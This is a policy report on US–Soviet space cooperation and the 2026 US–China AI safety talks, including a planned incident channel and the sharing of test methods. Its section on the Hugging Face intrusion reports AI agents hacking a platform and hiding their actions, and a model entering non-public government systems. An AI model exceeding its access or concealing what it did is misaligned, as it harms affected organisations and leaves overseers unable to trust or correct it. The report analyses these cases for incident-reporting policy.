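Soviet engineers disclosed the most while Americans were preparing to board a Soyuz for the joint mission, sharing private details of both the 1971 and 1975 accidents. NASA could otherwise have refused to fly, and Bushuyev, as an engineer, also wanted to persuade Lunney that the rocket was sound. But these incentives applied only to problems that affected the joint work. If Lazarev's rocket had failed a year after Apollo–Soyuz, nobody in Moscow would have had a comparable reason to brief NASA in detail.

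Some dangers are hard to hide because other people can see them. The Soviets could not have hidden the deaths of three cosmonauts who had been on television, or a falling satellite that American radar was tracking. But they hid a fire in a closed chamber for 25 years. A government whose rival can already see part of the truth loses less by admitting the rest, so good independent monitoring may encourage disclosure as much as goodwill does.

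American engineers mostly told the Soviet Union about accidents without being asked. NASA published its investigation of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire within months because it had to answer to Congress, and it received nothing comparable in return. Publishing the report was still worthwhile because NASA's own contractors needed it most.

### American and Chinese spacecraft

NASA and China's space agency have exchanged warnings about collisions, a danger that lasts as long as both countries have spacecraft in orbit. China's Tianwen-1 probe reached Mars in February 2021, when American, European, Indian and Emirati craft were already orbiting it. The two agencies held working-level meetings from January to March, according to Click2Houston's *US, China consulted on safety as their crafts headed to Mars* (2021), and China gave NASA its probe's position and velocity. Wu Weiren, a senior Chinese space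 engineer, said the exchange went both ways, according to Caixin Global's *China and US Exchange Mars Probes Data Despite Frosty Political Relations* (2021).

The Wolf Amendment required NASA to certify the project to Congress first. This was easy because an orbit reveals little about how a spacecraft was built. German radio amateurs were working out Tianwen-1's position from its signals anyway.

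A report by NASA JPL (2021) from that June shows how the data were used. The laboratory's software predicts the paths of everything known to be orbiting Mars. For each pair, it calculates how close the orbits come where they cross, how far apart in time the two objects pass that point, and how near they will get to each other. It lists a red warning if a pair is predicted to fall below set limits within 14 days. The June run covered eight working spacecraft, including Tianwen-1, along with three dead ones and the two moons of Mars, and it produced no red warnings. Without the Chinese data, NASA could not have properly checked the seven pairs that matched Tianwen-1 with another working spacecraft.

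The United States and China can track each other's satellites, but they cannot see what the operators plan to do next. China's crewed space station moved to avoid Starlink satellites, operated by the American company SpaceX, on 1 July and 21 October 2021. In a complaint to the United Nations, quoted in The Space Review, China said that the second satellite had been manoeuvring continuously and that its plans were unknown. The United States replied that its tracking had found no significant risk of collision, and that it would have warned China if it had. Chinese officials answered that they had emailed the American side several times and received no reply.

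The channel has since improved. Alvin Drew, who leads NASA's work on space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney in October 2025 that for years, when NASA expected a close pass with a Chinese satellite, it had written to the Chinese asking them not to move their satellite while it moved its own. The day before he spoke, China's space agency had for the first time written to NASA about a close pass, and had offered to move its own satellite.

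That habit does not extend to companies. In December 2025 SpaceX reported that a satellite from a commercial Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that the operators had not coordinated with SpaceX beforehand.

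## Keeping an exchange going when relations break down

In May 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union renewed their space agreement for another five years. By the end of 1982 it had lapsed, the joint working groups had ended, and the two governments were starting no new bilateral projects. Three projects involving both countries kept running through the worst years. Comparing them with projects that stopped gives some idea of what helps an exchange survive a political break.

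### How the agreement ended

The 1977 renewal mostly continued earlier work, such as the exchange of lunar soil and American experiments on Soviet biological satellites. NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences also set up two working groups, one for science and one for operations, to plan a joint flight of the Space Shuttle and a Salyut station. A third group was to consider an international space platform. Neither project got past the study stage.

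The joint flight was the first project to be dropped, and officials were already setting it aside in 1978, more than a year before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Disputes followed over arms control, Soviet troops in Cuba and American recognition of China. By the end of the decade the United States had also cut the smaller projects heavily, according to the *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, but Washington left the agreement in force.

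On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the Solidarity trade union. President Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he announced that the United States would not renew expiring exchange agreements. The space agreement ran for five years and needed both governments to extend it, so Washington could let it expire in May 1982. Agreements on energy and on science and technology lapsed the same year, according to a document in the Reagan Library, while those on the environment, health and artificial hearts stayed active. If the space agreement had renewed automatically, the White House would have had to publicly cancel it and defend the decision.

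American scientists lost out when the United States let the space agreement expire in protest. Some told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1984 that Soviet institutes had just begun taking American planetary scientists into their laboratories when the agreement ended. The State Department had reported to the Senate in 1982 that the space agreement was one of four from which the United States gained more than the Soviet Union. Few people expected the loss to change Soviet policy. The office described the purpose as "to protest, not to deter", and cited a National Academy of Sciences study that found little evidence that ending such agreements influenced other governments.

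France kept its space programme with the Soviet Union going through the crisis over Poland, so the crisis did not make a break in cooperation inevitable. Jean-Loup Chrétien, a French air force pilot, flew to the Salyut 7 station in June 1982, a month after the American agreement lapsed. French officials thought the science and the contact were worth more than a symbolic protest.

In 1984 the two countries also closed the cold line, the weather data link between Moscow and Washington. The closure may have had little to do with politics, because the World Meteorological Organization's network was by then carrying the same kind of data.

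### Experiments on Soviet biological satellites

American scientists flew experiments on four Soviet satellites that carried animals into orbit and brought them back. They flew eleven on Kosmos 782 in 1975, seven on Kosmos 936 in 1977, fourteen on Kosmos 1129 in 1979 and four on Kosmos 1514 in December 1983. The last flight, which carried monkeys, came three months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, including a member of the US Congress.

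The Americans built each experiment as a self-contained package. Their specialists took it to Moscow and explained how to look after it until launch, but Soviet officials did not let them attend the launch or the recovery. Most of the equipment raised few worries about technology transfer. In one case, Soviet engineers accepted an American package that was over the weight limit.

The two sides had planned the 1983 flight before the agreement lapsed, and they had a second legal basis for it. According to a State Department memorandum of January 1985, in the Reagan Library's *Space Programs* file, the biological flights continued under the 1971 agreement between NASA and the Soviet Academy. The department had just written to NASA approving another flight. NASA was not flying monkeys itself and wanted the data. The memorandum suggests that any new agreement might also be between agencies, since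 a lower-profile document might suffer less from "a future chill in relations".

The biological flights partly support that idea. The 1971 agreement gave officials a way to continue, but they could still have refused. Scientists at the Office of Technology Assessment's workshop gave other reasons for the project's success: narrow scientific aims, officials on both sides with authority to carry out their plans, and years of working together. Soviet doctors also kept sending bone scans of Salyut crews to NASA.

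### Finding crashed aircraft from orbit

In 1967 a 16-year-old girl survived a plane crash in California and starved to death waiting for rescuers. In 1971 American regulators required small aircraft to carry emergency radio beacons, but a beacon helped only if someone flew close enough to pick up its signal. When a plane carrying Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, disappeared in Alaska in 1972, crews searched for 39 days and found nothing.

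Canada, the United States and France began developing satellites to listen for the beacons, a project called SARSAT. The Soviet merchant marine ministry was planning a similar system for ships, called COSPAS. On 23 November 1979 the four countries agreed in Leningrad to make the two work together, and the system became known as COSPAS–SARSAT. It works like this:

1. A crash or a crew member switches on a beacon.
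2. A satellite passing over the area picks up the signal. The early satellites circled the Earth about every 100 minutes and, according to eoPortal's *COSPAS-SARSAT*, could pick up beacons in an area roughly 4,000 kilometres across.
3. The satellite passes the signal to a ground station. It can store signals from newer beacons until a station comes into range, so those beacons work anywhere in the world.
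4. The ground station calculates where the beacon is.
5. A national control centre sends the position to the nearest rescue service.

The calculation depends on the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren sound higher as it approaches and lower as it moves away. The frequency received from a 406-megahertz beacon starts up to about 9 kilohertz too high and ends about as much too low. When it matches the beacon's true frequency, the satellite is at its closest point, which gives the beacon's position along the satellite's path. The frequency drops abruptly if the satellite passes nearly overhead and gradually if it passes far away, so the rate of the drop gives the beacon's distance from the path. Two places, one on each side of the path, fit the same readings, and the Earth's rotation or another pass usually shows which is right.

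The method requires a beacon with a steady frequency. The older beacons, which transmitted at 121.5 megahertz, drifted in frequency, so the system could locate them only to within about 20 kilometres, compared with 2.5 kilometres for the newer type. About 98 per cent of the alarms on the older frequencies were false, mostly because of faulty beacons, and rescue services often waited for a second satellite pass before acting.

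The Soviet Union launched the joint search-and-rescue program's first satellite on 30 June 1982, five weeks after its space agreement with the United States lapsed. That July, a young couple's plane went missing in British Columbia, and an official search costing nearly two million dollars failed to find them. The young man's father kept looking with a pilot and a friend until they crashed too, according to Salem Press. The Soviet satellite picked up their beacon on 9 September, and rescuers reached all three survivors the next day. According to NOAA's *History of the SARSAT program*, the rescue crew believed that they would never have found the plane without the satellite.

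In June 1984 the only American satellite in the system failed, and for six months the service depended entirely on Soviet satellites. During those months, the four countries signed a second memorandum to make the experiment permanent. State Department policy at the time was to finish existing space projects with Moscow and start no new ones.

By April 1985 the system had helped rescuers save about 374 people. None were from the Soviet Union or its allies, because Soviet aircraft and ships did not routinely carry beacons, while more than 200,000 American civilian aircraft did. Moscow probably kept paying partly for the credit of saving Western lives and partly because it planned to use the system for its own merchant fleet.

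The four countries signed a treaty in July 1988. Levesque (2009), in *Cospas-Sarsat 1979-2009*, writes that the treaty eased the political pressure that returned whenever a government had to pay for new satellite equipment. Levesque ran the system's secretariat, so he had reason to praise the arrangement, but it did outlast the Soviet Union, whose obligations Russia took over in January 1992. Rescuers had used the system to save more than 27,000 people by 2009, and 45 nations were taking part by 2025, according to Benson (2025), in *Global search and rescue system gets recognition as real lifesaver*.

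### American instruments at Halley's Comet

The United States did not send a spacecraft to Halley's Comet when it returned in 1986, but three American instruments flew on the two Soviet VEGA probes, which passed Venus on the way. John Simpson of the University of Chicago built a counter for the comet's dust. Boris Ragent of NASA built an instrument to study the clouds of Venus, and John Hsieh of the University of Arizona built one to analyse the comet's gas.

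None of the three instruments flew under an agreement between Washington and Moscow. Simpson's counter travelled inside a package from the Max Planck Institute in West Germany, and the other two went through Hungary. The State Department approved Simpson's work as a private activity. Soviet newspapers either left out the American involvement or denied it. Each government could therefore let the work go ahead without explaining why it was cooperating with the other.

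The January 1985 memorandum describes these arrangements with some amusement. With "some collusion on the part of the NASA leadership", American scientists had found ways to work with the Soviets through the French, the Hungarians "and even Bulgarians". Participants complained of a maze of agencies that had to check their plans for technology transfer, but the reviewers eventually accepted every proposal.

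The Soviet VEGA probes also helped guide the European Space Agency's Giotto to Halley's Comet. They reached the comet on 6 and 9 March 1986, a few days before Giotto, which was to fly much closer. NASA's antennas tracked the VEGA probes so that European controllers could locate the comet's nucleus more precisely, and Giotto passed within about 600 kilometres of it. NASA, the Europeans, the Japanese and the Soviets arranged this through an informal group set up in 1981, although Moscow did not officially recognise the American role in it.

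### What the survivors had in common

| Project | Several member states | Visible life-saving | Low cost | Existing contracts or ties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological satellites | No, for the American part | No | Yes | 1971 agreement and long acquaintance | Continued |
| COSPAS–SARSAT | Yes | Yes | Fairly low, since the equipment rode on satellites with other jobs | Memorandum signed a month before the invasion of Afghanistan | Continued and grew |
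| Halley instruments | Yes | No | Yes, for the Americans | Personal and institutional ties | Flew |
| Shuttle–Salyut | No | Only as a possible rescue service | No | Agreement to study it | Set aside from 1978 |
| Cold line | No | Indirectly, through forecasts | Yes | In use since 1964 | Closed in 1984 |

The three exchanges that survived were cheap and relied on people or institutions that already knew each other. Critics therefore had little to attack, and no leader had to defend a large new commitment. But the cold line had the same advantages and still closed, perhaps because the two countries no longer needed it.

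Having several member states made it harder to leave COSPAS–SARSAT, since an American withdrawal would have broken promises to Canada and France. In the Halley project, the involvement of other countries made cooperation easier for both governments to defend politically. The biological flights continued without a multilateral arrangement, so such an arrangement is helpful but not essential.

COSPAS–SARSAT's life-saving purpose seems to have mattered most when governments had to make a new decision. Officials could let the biological flights and the Halley instruments go ahead under older arrangements or through other countries, but COSPAS–SARSAT needed public approval from both governments after relations had broken down. They ratified the first memorandum in 1980, despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and signed the second in 1984. Only three exchanges survived, and COSPAS–SARSAT both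 saved lives and had several members, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

By 1984, American and Soviet scientists had kept in contact for two years without an agreement between their governments, and several Americans thought their Soviet colleagues had become more open since about 1983. Soviet officials warned that year that even this contact could not last without an agreement. The warning was partly justified, because scientists in both countries said the lack of an agreement limited what they could do. It was probably also a way to press Washington, since Moscow blamed the United States for ending the agreement. The evidence suggests that existing contacts could continue for some years, but new joint projects were much harder to start.

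### Does cooperation improve relations or follow them?

After the 1975 docking, John Yardley, who ran NASA's spaceflight programmes, said that the project had improved relations between the two countries "in our small way". Eight senators who visited Moscow in 1983 wanted to revive the lapsed agreements for a similar reason. Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet specialist on the United States, wrote in 1984 that joint work in space could build trust between the two peoples and their leaders.

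Others thought that political relations shaped cooperation. The Soviet writer S. V. Petrunin said in 1980 that cooperation in space "depends on the general state of political relations". In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that such cooperation usually grew out of good relations, and found little evidence that it could produce them. *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, in NASA's documentary history, describes space cooperation as linked to American foreign policy from the start.

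The timing supports the second view. The two governments began arms control talks in 1969, before signing the space agreement in 1972. The docking of July 1975 was the greatest success of their cooperation in space, but the Soviet Union resumed anti-satellite weapons tests the next year, and relations got steadily worse. COSPAS–SARSAT worked well throughout the early 1980s but did not visibly shorten the freeze.

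Political relations also improved before space cooperation resumed. Reagan called for renewed cooperation in June 1984, and that October he signed a congressional resolution in favour of it. The Soviet government did not take up his offer of a joint practice rescue in orbit, and it objected to his Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defence system that would include weapons in space. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and met Reagan that November and again in October 1986. The two governments signed a new space agreement on 15 April 1987, nearly three years after Reagan's first call. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) also credits political rapprochement with making possible the next step, the Shuttle's flights to the Russian station Mir.

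American officials also saw space cooperation as a political tool. In February 1985 a State Department memorandum recommended more of it, partly as a "foil" for Soviet propaganda against the Strategic Defense Initiative. In March, White House staff suggested that Reagan propose talks in a speech, and noted that the Soviets had lost contact with Salyut 7 and might welcome American help regaining control of it. A Soviet sentry in East Germany had just shot dead an American officer, and the CIA asked whether the offer should wait until the shooting was resolved to Washington's satisfaction. Cosmonauts repaired the station themselves that June.

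Supporters of cooperation can reply that relations might have been even worse without it. Nobody can test that, but there is better evidence for smaller benefits. Loren Graham, an American historian of Soviet science, wrote in 1978 that dissident Soviet scientists felt safer because of their links with the West. So contact can protect individuals even if it does not change government policy.

Staying in contact may also make it easier to resume cooperation. The 1987 agreement created five joint working groups, and the first to meet was the one for space life sciences, where the two sides had kept flying experiments together and already knew each other. According to Reichhardt's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open*, the group reached a tentative agreement to exchange data and planned to update the medical study that the two countries had published in the 1970s.

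The United States and Russia have kept cooperating in space even though their relations have become bad again. Adam Gadd, a researcher at the Swedish Defence University, argued in The Japan Times in 2021 that countries can work together in particular fields when the wider relationship is tense, and noted that the United States had extended its space agreement with Russia to 2030. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next year, but American and Russian crews continued to fly together to the International Space Station. The American part of the station supplies power to the Russian part, and Russian engines help keep the station in orbit, so neither country could leave quickly without putting its own crew at risk.

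## The US–China AI safety talks as they stand

The Cold War exchanges that survived a political break already had people, agreements or hardware in place. The AI talks between Washington and Beijing have little of this yet. By 5 December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to open an incident channel for AI. Neither had said publicly who would run the channel or when it should be used.

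The talks mainly concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI make the strongest models, and those from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are slightly behind.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed to start AI talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

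Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, so Washington accepted no new limit. Neither side had to reveal how it commands its nuclear forces, and neither can check that the other is keeping its word.

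Accounts differ on what President Trump and Xi settled about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. Lim and Kok's account fits later events better, because officials were still working out the arrangements in September.

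Each side attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. James Webb had made a similar prediction about Moscow in the 1960s. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations are weak evidence of why the talks happened, since each makes the side offering it look stronger.

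The former American officials in Chow's article gave a more practical reason to talk. They said Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. NASA's managers said much the same about Apollo–Soyuz. Beijing can expect to learn about American AI in return.

### What the governments agreed in September

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

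Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it had taken place within their regular trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the statement. The ministry left out the Geneva meeting, perhaps because it was counting only the trade consultations.

One advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that Bessent and He already meet often and can each reach his president quickly. Another is that the Wolf Amendment covers the White House science office but not the Treasury. But a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI talks as well. The 1972 space agreement created a similar problem when it tied the medical and weather groups to a summit.

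Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel. Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. The table compares them with what each government said in November.

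| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release | Expected subject, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |
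| Human control | Humans involved in major military actions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, although researchers normally use the term for a system far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese announcement used "AI" throughout. The difference could cause trouble if officials have to decide whether an accident with an ordinary model counts as a "super intelligence incident".

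The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of the technology, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

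### Test methods, Shenzhen and the missing November round

The September announcements committed the two sides only to exchanging views and opening a line of communication. In early October, the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?") that Chinese negotiators had run short of time and planned to take up specific problems in November. The account is linked to Chinese state television, so its articles are a fair guide to what Beijing wants people to expect.

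It listed three subjects. The two countries would discuss how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major one. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. They would also place AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a say.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the American agenda. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the speech.

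Model evaluations test what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. Exchanging test methods would go beyond warnings, because each country could use the other's methods to examine its own models. But only the American side had raised the subject. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), China's public summary of the dialogue did not include it.

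Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua did not report any understanding about military decisions.

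That came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on it. His wording varied, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

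The first of these promises would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might allow that drone to act alone once a commander had launched the operation. In 2024 both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons. Until Beijing publishes a commitment here too, other governments have only Bessent's word for what Xi accepted, though China's silence does not prove that Xi refused.

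It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. By 5 December there was no public sign of a separate technical meeting. Officials may have met quietly, or may have counted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue.

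Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026, a frequency Bessent called historic in his New York speech, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Frequent summits give officials deadlines, as the planned 1975 flight did for NASA and its Soviet partners. But specialists have to do the detailed work between summits, and there is little evidence so far that any have started.

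### How the incident channel would work

Neither government has said who would answer the line. Treasury and trade officials negotiated it, but they could not judge from a colleague's description whether a model had escaped its developer's control. Cybersecurity agencies could, but the most expert American one, the National Security Agency (NSA), also spies on China. Chinese officials would have reason to wonder whether the agency's questions were meant to limit damage or gather intelligence.

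The governments have not said what would trigger an alert either. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted by EconoTimes, argues that they have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical failure for an attack. If officials report every odd piece of model behaviour, the other side will stop paying attention, but if they wait for proof of serious harm, the warning will come too late to be useful.

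It is also unclear what should follow an alert. The receiving government might want technical details, a chance to question the engineers, or a promise that the company has shut the system down. When Gilruth asked about Soyuz 11 in 1971, he received an assurance that he could not check. An official in Beijing or Washington would have the same problem unless the two sides agreed beforehand on what a first report must contain.

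The hardest gap concerns companies. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a research institute in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private firms were missing from the plan. During Apollo–Soyuz, the engineers who knew about a fault spoke to the other side by telephone themselves. With AI, a company's staff would probably notice a problem first. They would have to tell their own government, which would then have to decide whether to tell the other government.

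The two countries also have a poor record with direct lines. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China, in turn, says that its emails about Starlink satellites in 2021 went unanswered.

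Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the two governments can set up the channel without first trusting each other's strategy, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. This is a good argument for setting up the channel, but past failures happened when one side chose not to answer, and procedures alone will not prevent that.

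*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Glynn Lunney and Konstantin Bushuyev were talking regularly well before the launch failure of April 1975. Nobody has yet publicly proposed how often the AI contacts would speak when nothing is wrong.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. Investigators found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

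An alert to Beijing would have been useful. Chinese laboratories distribute many of their models through Hugging Face, so their files and accounts could have been at risk. Chinese engineers who saw hundreds of coordinated agents attacking the platform might also have suspected American intelligence. They could have learned from even a short message that the agents came from a company's system, whether the agents were still running, and what signs of intrusion to look for.

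There is no public evidence that Washington sent one. The incident channel did not exist in July, and Bessent proposed it two months later. OpenAI would also have had to know what its agents were doing before it could tell anyone, which is harder when agents hide their actions.

Some of the help in this case came from China without government involvement. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Delangue sells services built around open models, so the story suits his business, but it shows that an accident at an American laboratory can leave the victim depending on Chinese technology.

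A smaller incident shows how hard it would be to set a threshold. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. A rule based only on visible harm would miss such a case, but if the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would surely have wanted to know at once.

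### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them.

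The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They did not mention telling any other government. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. There is no public sign that the United States privately warned Beijing.

The planned channel probably would not have covered this. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's models, but here the models had found something dangerous while researchers were testing them, and none had malfunctioned. A definition limited to accidents and loss of control would leave out dangerous discoveries, which may be the more common problem as models improve.

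Washington had a reason to warn Beijing. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so anyone who uses the affected algorithms is exposed, including Chinese companies and hospitals. Criminals who broke into Chinese banks could also harm the banks' American customers and partners. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too, so a Chinese team might find the same flaws.

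The case against a detailed warning is stronger for a weak algorithm than for the Hugging Face intrusion. Chinese intelligence could use the algorithm's name to decide which American communications to attack, and if it also had the method for breaking it, it could begin at once. American spies might also prefer that China not hurry to repair its own systems. Washington could have described the signs of the Hugging Face intrusion without giving China much new capability.

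American officials chose to warn publicly without giving the details. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to the new standards immediately, and the companies made their own announcement three days later. Chinese officials could read both announcements and act on them, as Soviet officials could with the 1962 speech about locks on nuclear weapons. They learned that they should replace their cryptography, but not exactly what was wrong with it.

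### Pressure on both governments

Trump has rejected international control of AI even while his officials negotiated with China. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Roytburg notes that Xi sounded more cooperative a few hours later, saying the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

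These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because an incident channel does not restrict what any company may build. But officials can only use it to share what they know. A federal requirement that laboratories report accidents would give them that information. Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails of this kind for fear of losing the American lead.

Bessent has to defend the talks while promising to win the race. In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). After Shenzhen he said that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

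American accusations of theft further complicate the talks. On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless. The accused firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Their engineers would be among the first to know if a leading Chinese model went wrong, so Washington needs reports from the same companies it has accused.

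Chips are the most concrete dispute. Looser American export controls were one of Xi's main requests for the September visit. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them.

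Xi met Trump although the dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This is a better sign for the talks than any of the official statements, because China could have made chips a condition for talking about AI, as Moscow once made disarmament a condition for cooperating in space.

Beijing objects to safety measures that would stop it catching up. Its foreign ministry rejected a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Less than two weeks later he asked the UN Security Council for a global system of incident alerts, a kind of cooperation Beijing accepts.

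In July, China also launched its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned at the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Chinese officials can use this support to argue that a wider group of countries than the two leading ones should set the rules. They can also use it to delay, although Washington and Beijing could agree first on how to report an accident.

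Both governments can accept warnings because a warning does not slow their companies down. Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who wrote the Caixin article, proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be much harder to agree on, because a required test protects people only if a company holds back a model that fails it.

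## Choosing which AI safety research to share

Scott Bessent wants the AI dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release. A rival can learn more from a test method than from a warning, so officials need a way to judge which safety research they can safely share.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks of joint research. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, in ways that neither government wants. It could help the rival more than the leader. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers must describe before they can judge how an AI system might attack it. And it could let one side hide a back door in software that both sides use.

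Safety research can also make AI models more capable, because the same technique often serves both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people preferred. Developers use RLHF to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes models more useful. Safety testing can have the same effect, because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance in order to learn the worst it can do. One such method, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions.

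### What the 2025 framework favours

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Research area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
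| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are the judgements of 22 authors, all of whom worked at institutions in Europe or North America. A Chinese team might have rated some risks differently.

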